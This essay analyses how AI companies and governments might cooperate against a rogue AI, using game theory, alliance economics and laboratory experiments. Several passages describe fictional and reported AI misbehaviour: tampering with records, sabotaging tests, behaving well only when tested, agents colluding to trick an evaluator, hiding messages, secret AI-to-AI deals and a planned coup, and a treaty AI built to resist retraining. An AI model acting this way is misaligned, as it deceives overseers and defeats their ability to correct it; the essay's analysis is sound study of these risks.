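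An invented example shows how far combined effort can fall short. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1, and the chance of missing the rogue after x units of combined effort is e^(−x). If detection is worth 10 to Alder, it adds effort until 10e^(−x) = 1, when the chance of a miss is one in ten. Detection is worth only 5 to Birch, which would have stopped at one in five, so Birch adds nothing. If they maximised their joint benefit, they would continue until the chance was one in fifteen. With nineteen companies that each value detection at 10, the chance of a miss is still one in ten, but the best level for the group is one in 190. Varian proves more generally that as a group of identical members grows, its total effort stays the same while the ideal amount rises. A rogue AI whose copies shared a single aim would not have this problem.

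In Varian's model, again only one party contributes when protection depends on the best effort. That party is the one with the most to gain relative to its cost, which may not be the one with the lowest cost.

Free-riding is less tempting when protection depends on the weakest effort, because a party that does less than the others lowers its own protection too. Experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed that people free-ride least in this case and most when protection depends on the best effort. But no party gains by doing more than the others either, so if each expects the others to do nothing, none has a reason to act. Parties may also know only their own costs, and Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, show that even the best equilibrium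 is then inefficient.

### Sorting the five tasks

Detection depends mostly on the sum of the companies' efforts, because each additional set of records they compare raises the chance of noticing the rogue. If the rogue were careless enough for one company to identify it alone, detection would depend on the best single effort, but a capable rogue would probably spread itself thinly across companies.

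Attribution depends on the best single effort, because one sound identification is enough for everybody if they believe it. If the rogue descends from Birch's model, Birch can investigate most easily but has the most to lose from publishing the answer. This is the mismatch in Varian's model, where the party that could do the work most easily may leave it to others.

Warning also depends on the best effort. A single message can reach every incumbent, and a second adds little except confirmation.

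Containment depends on the weakest effort, since one neglected data centre can reinfect the rest.

Recovery involves different kinds of work. Alder restores its own servers for its own benefit, so there is little free-riding in that task, and any spare capacity that companies lend one another adds to the total available. But the search for surviving copies of the rogue AI is only as thorough as its least careful part, so recovery should be grouped with containment.

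### When one volunteer would be enough

Attribution and warning can fail because everyone waits for someone else to act. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which any one player can secure a benefit for the whole group by making a sacrifice, and all lose if nobody does. Suppose that an incumbent loses 3 by sending a warning, through lost customers and embarrassment, and that the successful response is worth 4 to every incumbent. A lone incumbent would send the warning for a net gain of 1, but in a group each would prefer that another sent it, because it would then gain the full 4.

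If the incumbents are alike and cannot consult, the symmetric solution is for each to act with some probability. Let n be the number of incumbents and q the probability that any one of them abstains. Acting is worth 4 − 3 = 1 for certain. Abstaining is worth 4 unless all the others abstain too, which makes its average value 4(1 − q^(n−1)). The two values must be equal, or everyone would switch to the better option. Therefore

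q = (3/4)^(1/(n−1)).

With two incumbents, each abstains 75 per cent of the time, and neither acts 56 per cent of the time. With five, each abstains 93 per cent of the time, so the chance that nobody acts rises to 70 per cent even though there are more potential volunteers.

The five can expect a gain of only 1 each, or 5 in total. If they named one member to send warnings, the total would be 17, and the sender would be no worse off. This arrangement is stable because the sender knows that nobody else will act. The incumbents only have to agree on the sender in advance. They could also use a confidential channel to reduce the burden of sending a warning. If that burden fell from 3 to 0.3, the chance that none of the five acted would fall from 70 to 4 per cent.

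People are often more willing to volunteer than the game assumes. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to all but one member of each group. Any of the others could offer to give up $1 in some sessions, or $4 in others, so that the member left out would receive as much as the volunteer kept. Only the first volunteer paid. The researchers classed between 15 and 36 per cent of subjects as people who wanted to do the good deed themselves, and the share was highest when helping cost $1 and the organisers named the donors. At those rates, a random group of five would have a 56 to 89 per cent chance of including at least one such person. An engineer at Alder may well be one, but an intent-aligned AI would follow Alder's board, which may not be as willing.

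### When everyone has to succeed

Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that eager volunteers can overcome free-riding unless a task needs widespread participation. Containing a rogue AI does need it. Suppose the rogue has copies in five jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction has an independent 90 per cent chance of removing all the copies on its territory. The chance that all five succeed is 59 per cent. With ten jurisdictions, it is 35 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all five succeed, each would need about a 98 per cent chance of success.

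Real failures would not be fully independent. If all five used the same removal tool, they would tend to succeed or fail together, which would bring the joint chance closer to 90 per cent. But if the tool missed one hiding place, all five could fail.

By the same arithmetic, help does most good when it goes to the least reliable jurisdiction. If four jurisdictions are 99 per cent reliable and the fifth only 50 per cent, all five succeed together 48 per cent of the time. Making the four perfect raises this to 50 per cent, whereas bringing the fifth up to 90 per cent raises it to 86 per cent.

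The fifth jurisdiction may be doing all it can. If it has the means to do more, its willingness depends on what it gains by acting once the others have. Barrett distinguishes two such cases for diseases in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. If the last infected country gains by eliminating a disease after all the others have done so, countries mainly need assurance that the rest will act. If it does not gain, they face a prisoner's dilemma and need enforcement. A government that earned a lot from the rogue's server rentals might not gain by acting, even after all the others had.

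### Free-riding among AI developers

AI developers may free-ride on one another long before a rogue AI appears. Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that developers do too little research on catastrophic risks. This research has large upfront costs, and competitors can use many of the results without paying. Developers spend heavily on making their products reliable because customers reward them for it, but precautions against rare disasters bring no dependable commercial advantage.

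Developers also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt careful developers along with careless ones. A careless developer therefore bears only part of the harm from its own risks, while benefiting from the trust that others have earned.

Trout supports the claim of neglect with a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey does not show that free-riding is the cause, because a race for market share, which Trout also describes, would have a similar effect. But the free-riding argument fits joint defence particularly well, because if Alder paid for a method of recognising escaped copies of any model, it would be just as useful to Birch.

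### Ways to pay for the defence

One actor may pay for everybody if, as Barrett argues, its own gain exceeds the whole cost. The United States met this condition for polio vaccines, which the rest of the world then used. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, Anomaly (2009) gives the example of an asteroid-deflection system, but adds that leaders would still prefer another capable country to pay. A superpower or leading developer could fund an attribution laboratory and publish its warnings to all, but it could not remove copies of a rogue AI from data centres it did not control.

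For those, side payments are more useful. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, gained a fund in 1990 through which industrial countries covered developing countries' extra costs. By the time of Barrett's chapter, the fund had raised $1.6 billion with no serious non-payment problems. Incumbents could similarly send engineers to a weak jurisdiction, or compensate Birch for the customers it disconnects. But paying jurisdictions for failing to act would be a mistake, because it would reward them for staying weak.

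Contributions can also be conditional. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the listed chemicals, had ratified it, so a country that joined knew it would not be acting alone. Members also restricted trade with outsiders, who lost markets as a result. Barrett contrasts this with the Atlantic tuna agreement, whose trade penalties had little effect on fishing countries that could sell their catch elsewhere. Cloud companies could agree to block traffic from any provider that refused to remove a rogue AI's copies. They would have good reason to carry out the threat, because an infected provider endangers them, but blocking would hurt the provider only if most of the market had joined the agreement.

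Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, favours compulsory insurance against catastrophes. If developers had to insure one another through a jointly owned mutual, the mutual would pay for accidents at any of them. It would therefore gain from safety research that no single developer would fund, and all the members would share the cost. Trout accepts that insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI. Developers are unlikely to form a mutual on their own, so the proposal depends on a legal mandate.

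The right mandate depends on the task. In Varian's model, when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, a fine works best on whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. When safety depends on the weakest effort, courts should instead set a standard of care and charge only those who fall below it. Governments can impose such rules on Alder and Birch. Nobody can impose them on governments, so the nearest substitute among states is an agreed division of costs. NATO's members split the cost of common pipelines and depots by negotiated percentages, and Olson and Zeckhauser found that under this arrangement smaller members paid a larger share of their income than big ones did.

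### Whether catastrophic stakes change the incentive

In the volunteer's dilemma, incumbents are much less likely to free-ride when survival is at risk, provided they recognise the stakes. If a successful response were worth 400 instead of 4, while a warning still cost 3, the chance that none of five incumbents acted would fall from 70 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But while the rogue is only a few odd accounts, the benefit of a warning looks small and the embarrassment is certain. The cost of acting can also rise with the danger, since a more serious threat may require shutting down data centres, which is far more expensive than sending a message.

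Olson and Zeckhauser allow for an exception in all-out war or extreme insecurity, when a country might not cut its own effort as its allies do more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew. In their model, this ends the lopsided sharing of the burden, but the total effort is still too small because each ally ignores how its effort benefits the others.

Smallpox eradication is a harder case for the objection. It saved the world about $1.35 billion a year for roughly $100 million of international assistance. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts the ratio of benefits to costs at more than 400 to one and argues that, in theory, free-riding should not have been a problem. Yet money was hard to raise, and the campaign "very nearly failed". Voluntary contributions only trickled in even when the disease remained only in the Horn of Africa.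 Barrett's earlier chapter suggests that governments did not understand how much they stood to gain.

Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox at home, so eradicating it worldwide mainly saved them the cost of vaccination. A rogue AI that visibly threatened them would give them a much stronger motive to pay. But once the threat was visible, a jurisdiction without trained engineers might have only days to find every copy of the AI on its territory, and money sent then could do little to help.

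## Whether AI systems inherit their principals' distrust

Political scientists and economists developed theories of alliances and free-riding to explain the behavior of people and the firms and governments they run. But in a response to a rogue AI, AI systems would probably handle much of the communication. Alder's system might notice the odd accounts, draft the warning and agree with Birch's system on which customers to disconnect, all within minutes. If AI systems can make deals that people cannot, the theories may be too pessimistic about cooperation.

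On the inheritance view, aligned AI systems would do little to help rivals cooperate, because an intent-aligned system withholds whatever its principal would withhold. If Alder's board thinks that Birch will misuse customer records, Alder's AI will guard those records, probably more consistently than an employee who is tired or has a friend at Birch. On the dissolution view, much distrust comes from human limits. People cannot check a million log entries overnight, prove what they intend or bind themselves to a commitment. AI systems may be better at all of this, so they might cooperate even if their principals still disliked each other just as much.

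*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) is closer to the inheritance view. It argues that bargaining between advanced AI systems could fail catastrophically even if developers had aligned them all, and that developers cannot safely leave the systems to solve this problem themselves.

### Aligned agents that still do badly

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate an AI's loyalty to its principal from its ability to cooperate with other AIs. In a delegation game, each principal hands its decisions to one agent, and the agents then deal with one another. Formally, the game is

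D = (S, u, û),

where S contains every possible combination of the agents' actions, u gives the value of each combination to each agent, and û gives its value to each principal. A control failure occurs when an agent acts against its own principal's preferences. A cooperation failure occurs when the agents get a poor result together, which can happen even if every agent is loyal.

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a seafront road. A car that has the road to itself gets 6 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces this to 3 each on the motorway or 0 each on the seafront. If each car has exactly its passenger's preferences, the motorway is better for it whatever the other does, since 3 is more than 2 and 6 is more than 0. Both cars take it, and each passenger gets 3. If one car had taken the seafront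 road, the average would have been 4, and the passengers could have taken turns on the motorway.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and rational agents can lose almost everything their principals could have gained. Their proof uses a prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each side gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its victim gets 0. Both agents defect, as their principals would have done in their place, so each side gets 0.01 instead of 0.99.

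The paper measures four properties, each of which can be high while the others are low. Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, and individual capability is how well it pursues them. Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another, and collective capability (CC) is how well the agents overcome their differences. The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. If every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly rational, and gives its principal's interests the same weight as the other agents give theirs, the limit reduces to

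loss ≤ r(1 − CC)(w* − w₀).

Here w* is the best average result the agents could reach, and w₀ is the worst result in which no agent could do better by changing only its own action. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. For the two cars, r is 1, w* is 4 and w₀ is 3, so the average loss is at most 1 − CC. Further work on alignment cannot reduce this loss, because alignment is already perfect.

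This only partly supports the inheritance view. It shows that alignment does not guarantee joint defence, but CC can take any value from zero to one, and the dissolution view depends on CC being high for advanced AI. CC covers any means of cooperating, including communication, commitments and institutions.

Even if CC were 1, the theory would guarantee only that no principal could gain more without another losing. The agents might still divide the gains unevenly, which matters to principals who care about relative gains. CC would also be hard to estimate in advance. In simulations, Sourbut and colleagues found that capabilities were far harder to estimate from data than alignment was, partly because observing agents that act only alone doesn't show how well they act together. Alder and Birch would have to let their systems work together before an emergency to learn how well they do so.

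### Why bargains fail, and what AI changes

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. War is costly, so some settlement should exist that both sides would prefer to fighting. The same puzzle arises if Alder and Birch would both lose by facing the rogue separately but still fail to agree.

Fearon found two convincing explanations. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They also face commitment problems, because one side would have an incentive to break the agreement later. He found a third explanation, that some disputed things cannot be divided, less compelling because states can usually offer payments or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) later argued that such disputes are also commitment problems.

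AI might reduce the problem of private information. Birch knows how far the rogue has spread through Birch's data centres, and may understate this to avoid embarrassment or overstate it to get help. The two companies could place an AI inspector inside Birch's network, let it read everything, have it answer one agreed question, and then erase the inspector. Alder would learn only whether a particular account had appeared in Birch's records, whereas a human inspector would also remember the other records they had read.

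But AI also makes deception easier. If Birch wanted to mislead Alder, its intent-aligned system could fabricate months of consistent logs. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, the American government orders an aligned AI and a misaligned one to test each other. The misaligned AI has already tampered with its own records, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in the other's. The human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the government eventually shuts down the misaligned one. The scenario still predicts that truth will be an advantage in the long run, because false accounts contain inconsistencies.

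Commitment problems may get worse. Fearon argues that they cause preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. Both would be better off with a deal, but the rising state cannot guarantee that it will honour the deal once it is stronger. AI developers can overtake one another in months, so two that are equally strong when they make a deal may soon be unequal. Negotiating faster does not fix this, since the doubt is about whether the deal will be kept afterwards.

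### A sharing game

A small game shows how much difference better information could make. Alder and Birch must each decide tonight whether to share what they know about the rogue. If both share, each gets 4. If neither does, each gets 2 from its own defences. If only one shares, the other gets 3 and the sharer gets 0, because it has exposed its weaknesses and learned nothing.

Let p be the probability, in Alder's judgement, that Birch will share. Sharing is worth 4p to Alder, and withholding is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Sharing is therefore better only if

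4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

Both companies prefer mutual sharing to any other outcome, but if each thinks the other is as likely to withhold as to share, both will withhold. Intent-aligned systems that inherit this estimate from their principals would also withhold, which is the simplest form of inherited distrust and requires no ill will.

A promise from Birch to share would not change much, because Birch would make the same promise if it meant to withhold. Birch benefits from Alder sharing in either case, getting 4 instead of 0 if Birch shares and 3 instead of 2 if it withholds.

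Verification can do better. Suppose Alder begins with p at one half, and its AI inspects Birch's preparations. The inspection passes 90 per cent of companies that are going to share and 20 per cent of those that are going to withhold. If Birch passes, p rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 per cent, and Alder should share. But if AI helps withholding companies fool the inspection, so that half of them pass, p rises only to 64 per cent, just below the threshold. A pass justifies sharing only if fewer than 45 per cent of withholding companies can fool the inspection. Birch needs a similar inspection of Alder, and both have to work.

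Now suppose that a company gets 5 instead of 3 when it withholds and the other shares, perhaps because it can search its rival's logs for commercial secrets. Withholding is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from sharing whatever the probability p, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Even if an inspection proved that Birch was about to share, Alder would do better to withhold, getting 5 instead of 4.

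Concern about relative gains can have the same effect even with the original payoffs, as it did in the stag hunt. In that case, verification alone doesn't help. The companies also need a large enough penalty for taking without sharing, or a way to make each company's sharing depend on the other's.

### Programs that read each other

Software offers an unusual way to do this, because one program can read another's code before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) developed it with computer-checked proofs. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's code, and both programs then choose their actions. The result is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

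Tennenholtz's example, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. In the sharing game where betrayal yields 5, suppose Alder and Birch both submit CliqueBot. The programs match, so both share and each company gets 4. If Birch instead submits a program that withholds, the programs no longer match, so Alder's also withholds and Birch gets 2. Birch therefore has no reason to switch, and the companies can sustain mutual sharing in a single round without a court or a penalty.

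CliqueBot is fragile, because a stray space in the code would end the cooperation. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") avoids this by searching for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one. No other program can exploit it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It states that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional,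 so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, it can also prove that both copies cooperate. If the search limit is large enough, both copies find that proof and cooperate.

The outcome also depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by studying DupocBot against a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. They proved that DupocBot defects while the trusting program cooperates. An incumbent whose AI shared by default could lose in the same way to another whose AI demanded proof.

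In principle, such programs can sustain any feasible result that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models can already write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

But Alder would have to know that the code it reads is the code that Birch runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can substitute a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side, the stable outcomes (when neither player randomises) are exactly those of the ordinary game in which nobody reads any code. If the payoff from betrayal is 5, both companies withhold. If it is 3, mutual sharing remains stable, but so does mutual withholding.

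Secrecy makes such substitutions hard to rule out. An AI system's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and developers guard these because a thief who copies them has the product. Weights are also much harder to reason about than a few lines of code. Birch could let Alder's AI question its system without revealing the weights, but the system might behave well only when it recognised a test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters misconduct only if a system cannot tell test questions from real ones. Partial openness can still help. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation was stable and how much emerged when more successful programs became more common.

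The principals can also override their programs. Once Alder has sent its records, Birch's board can order its AI to stop sharing, and an intent-aligned AI will obey. Delegation games leave this out because the principals in them are assumed to hand over their decisions completely. Alder therefore needs assurance about Birch's board as well as its software. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions among the "programs" that players might submit. A contract or statute could therefore bind the board while code binds the AI, within the limits of what the law lets competitors promise each other. Otherwise Birch would need an AI it could not overrule, which would make Birch's promises credible but leave it unable to correct the AI if something went wrong.

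### Consensus-1

The best-known proposal of this kind is in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In the more hopeful of its two endings, the United States has an aligned superintelligence called Safer-4, while China has DeepCent-2, which is secretly misaligned. American diplomats warn China about DeepCent-2 and offer to prove their case if China lets them examine its weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then supply tests for China to run itself. DeepCent-2 passes, and the Americans suspect that it sabotaged the tests. The warning is true and comes from an extremely capable aligned AI, but it fails because the governments distrust each other.

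The two AI systems then negotiate a treaty and design a third, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 must keep to the treaty even if it is later ordered otherwise or someone tries to retrain it. Both countries gradually replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, at matching speeds so that neither gains by stopping halfway. They do not have to find every old chip, because once most chips on both sides run treaty-abiding AI, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win something like a civil war at home.

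This deals with the main weaknesses of program equilibrium. The chips establish which program is running, neither country has to show the other its existing weights, and later leaders cannot override the result. It solves the commitment problem, but depends on knowing what Consensus-1 will do.

In the story, DeepCent-2 describes an acceptable peace treaty to China's leaders, but Consensus-1 also enforces a secret agreement that divides the resources of space between DeepCent-2 and Safer-4. Safer-4 tells the White House about this agreement, but nobody tells China. In 2030 the Chinese government loses power in a coup the AI systems had planned for years. The AI Futures Project scenario ends with a similar Consensus-1 and gives three reasons why leaders wrongly trust it: they think the treaty is narrower than it is, the AI systems are intelligent enough to trick them, and the main alternative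 is war. Leaders in a real emergency might well be in the same position.

Consensus-1 is designed to be permanent and to resist correction, which makes any mistake worse. It would not begin as a rogue AI, because its creators authorised it, but if they had specified its goals badly, they would have put something close to a rogue AI on most of the world's chips.

A replacement such as Consensus-1 would also arrive too late to contain a rogue AI. The replacement takes several months in *AI 2027* and nearly a year in the later scenario, where governments enforce the treaty in the meantime by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cutting high-speed cables between the remaining chips. In both stories, Consensus-1 also enforces a settlement with misaligned AI systems instead of helping anyone defeat them.

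Neither story is evidence that such a treaty would work. The later scenario's author tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many countries' interests. He ran into problems with both, and did not know whether the problems reflected the world or his own lack of imagination. The same group has since proposed a more cautious plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, and Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as a verified deal between the United States and China that keeps the whole process reversible.

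Developers need not go as far as Consensus-1. stefan.torges contrasts a single joint system with separate systems designed to be compatible. He thinks the joint system is better for the world, but that developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones. Alder and Birch could also jointly write a small program with one task, such as disconnecting a list of accounts at both companies simultaneously once both had approved the list. Engineers on each side could read all of its code, and it could expire after a week. Simultaneous disconnection would prevent the rogue from moving between their data centres during a clean-up, but the program would not help if either company refused to approve the list.

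### Whether AI systems would side with one another

AI systems that could make binding promises to one another could also use those promises against people. Duclaux and colleagues mostly treat cooperation between AI systems as a danger, since many safety methods rely on one AI to watch or challenge another. They cite reports from 2026 of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, including some that ended their own runs to get information for others.

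A more general argument for this worry began as an objection to a proposal to control several superintelligent systems of doubtful alignment by playing them off against one another. The proposal assumed that systems with different goals would have no loyalty to each other. Critics replied that the systems would not need loyalty, because they would see that they could gain more by taking control from humans and dividing the proceeds. They might trust each other to keep the bargain because they reasoned in similar ways and could predict one another, or because they could inspect each other's code. They could also hide messages in ordinary text and build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. Humans could do none of this, so they would be left out of the bargain.

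The critics add that the conclusion does not depend on exotic technology. Two colonial powers may hate each other far more than they dislike the people whose land they both want. But the powers' envoys meet constantly and understand each other well, while the inhabitants are heard only occasionally, so the powers tend to reach an agreement at the inhabitants' expense.

One reply is that AI systems would have no particular reason to form a single bloc. They would differ in their values, as people do, and human groups would ally with different systems. A hostile government might shelter a rogue that escaped from an American company, and the resulting conflict would have humans and AI systems on both sides. This makes AI systems less likely to unite, but it gives the incumbents little reason to feel safer. In the AI Futures Project scenario, an escaped AI tells governments that the United States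 shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries reject American inspections and begin to use it.

The argument relies on an earlier premise that is false of aligned systems, that none of the AI systems cares what happens to people. If a rogue offered a secret deal to Alder's intent-aligned system, that system would tell Alder. A conspiracy would have to exclude or deceive every aligned system, and a single report could expose it. The argument still applies to incumbents that only appear to be aligned, and the failed tests of DeepCent-2 illustrate how hard it might be to identify them.

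Intent alignment does not prevent an AI from making a deal with a rogue AI if its principal accepts the deal. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. Safer-4 bargains with it and accurately reports the whole discussion to the White House, which accepts the arrangement. Safer-4 is loyal to its principal throughout, and the Chinese government still falls. A government in C's position would therefore have reason to fear that A's aligned AI might side with the rogue against it. The two governments could promise to tell each other about any approach from a rogue AI. But DeepCent-2 made its offer in a form it could easily deny, and C would have no reliable way to discover that A had received such an offer.

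## Experiments on cooperation under a shared threat

Theories of alliances and free-riding explain why rivals might fail to unite, but not how often they do. Laboratory experiments can measure this on a small scale. Researchers typically give each participant some money and create a danger that the group can avert only if enough members pay.

### Paying to avoid a common disaster

Experiments on cooperation under a shared threat usually use the collective-risk game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to study cooperation on climate change. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what the others gave. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever money they have left. Otherwise, they may lose it all, depending on a random draw.

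*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of the games when the risk of loss was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses for comparison a later repeat at 90 per cent, in which eight of twelve groups succeeded.

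The groups that faced a 10 per cent risk had good reason to hold back. A player who pays an equal share of the target gives up 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player has a 90 per cent chance of keeping all 40, which is worth 36 on average. At a 90 per cent risk, the average falls to 4, so every group should want to reach the target. The groups that missed it at that risk therefore failed to coordinate, because no player can fill the pool alone and anyone who expects the others to hold back does best to hold back too.

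The break-even risk in this game is 50 per cent because the target takes half of the players' money. If the target were 24 units instead of 120, it would take a tenth of their money, and reaching it would be worthwhile at any risk above 10 per cent. Incumbents who acted while a rogue AI was still small might have to give up a similarly small share of their resources, so even a modest chance of disaster would justify joint action. But they could disagree about that chance. If Alder put it at 30 per cent and Birch at 5 per cent, Birch would refuse to contribute because it thought the risk was too low, not because Alder was a rival.

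### When nobody knows how much is enough

Players in the collective-risk game know exactly how much they need to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when they don't. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, and another €20 that they could not spend but could lose. A student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips, so even a group that bought all 100 cheap chips needed 50 expensive ones. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, knowing that neither was binding.

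When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Varying the loss from €10 to €20, instead of fixing it at €15, made no significant difference. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, all 20 groups suffered the loss, and they contributed on average about half as much as the groups that knew the threshold.

The incentives explain much of this. If a group knows the threshold and is one chip short of it, the missing chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. When the threshold is uncertain, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The chip also pays the buyer €0.05, so the buyer spends €1 to get €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the group should buy it, but no individual gains by doing so.

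Uncertainty also made the students' promises less reliable. Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher group targets and pledged slightly more than those who did, but between 75 and 82 per cent of them contributed less than they had pledged. Among students who knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged. In a questionnaire, the students said they had used proposals to encourage others to give. If AI companies behaved similarly, their public promises to help one another against a rogue AI would mean little as long as nobody knew how much help would be enough.

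In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. An individual gains by buying the expensive chips, if the others do their part, only when

X ≥ (c − b) × R,

where X is the loss, c is the price of an expensive chip, b is what each chip pays its buyer, and R is the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. With a loss of €15, this holds for ranges of up to 15.8 chips.

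The students behaved almost exactly as the formula predicts. With a range of 10 chips, four of ten groups guaranteed they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 20 chips, all ten groups suffered the loss, and so did all ten with a range of 30. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same sessions and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

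Incumbents trying to contain a rogue AI would be much more like the students who did not know the threshold, because they would not know how many copies existed or how many data centres they had to clean. The rogue could increase their uncertainty by hiding. Investigators who reduced that uncertainty would make the clean-up easier and give each incumbent a stronger reason to take part. But cooperation might improve only once little uncertainty was left, since narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 in the experiment did not save any group.

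The formula also implies that cooperation could survive a range of up to 158 chips, wider than any the students faced, if the loss were €150 instead of €15. So a rogue AI that threatened its victims with ruin might unite them even if they had little idea how much effort they needed. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses as large as €150. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a 2025 paper that summarizes later experiments, reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold.

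Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warnings of a climate threshold, though meant to reduce uncertainty, may come too late to act on or include too many false alarms to be useful. They would rather change the incentives directly, through trade restrictions or through technical standards that become more valuable to each user as others adopt them. They credit such standards with the success of MARPOL, a treaty that limits oil pollution from tankers. A shared system for tracing stolen AI models might work similarly. Alder would join for its own benefit once enough of its competitors had, whether or not it expected a rogue AI to appear.

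### Human enemies and former allies

The danger in these games is a lottery, but a rogue AI would fight back. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) gave participants a human enemy. Two allies competed against one opponent for a prize of 450 points. Each player chose how much to spend on fighting, and each side's chance of winning was its share of the total spending. If the allies won, they either split the prize equally or had to fight each other for it in a second contest, depending on the version of the game.

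For selfish players, theory predicts that allies who will share the prize spend 50 points between them while the opponent spends 100, which gives the allies a one in three chance of winning. They spend less because each stands to gain only half of the prize and would rather the other did the spending. If the allies expect to fight each other over the prize afterwards, each would spend 112.5 points on that second contest, which cuts the value of winning the first from 225 points to 112.5 for each of them. The predicted spending then falls to 18 points for the allies together and 72 for the opponent, and the allies' chance of winning falls to one in five.

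In the experiment, allies who knew they would share the prize peacefully spent half as much as their opponent, according to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012). The theory predicts this ratio, but both allies spent far more than selfish players should. Allies spent less if they expected to fight each other later. This finding is less secure, because Ke and colleagues found no such drop in an early version of their paper. In the published version, they also found that former allies fought each other harder than strangers did.

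After defeating a rogue AI, Alder and Birch would have a lot to fight over, including the customers of whichever company had suffered more and any research the rogue had produced. The researchers recommend that allies agree on how to divide the spoils before the conflict begins. AI companies might, for example, promise not to recruit each other's customers for some months after an attack.

An enemy can also make people cooperate more with each other. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021) describes an earlier experiment by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef in which people contributed more to their own team when their contributions also harmed a rival team. But those participants were already on the same side, whereas Alder and Birch are rivals, so their existing loyalties would work against an alliance.

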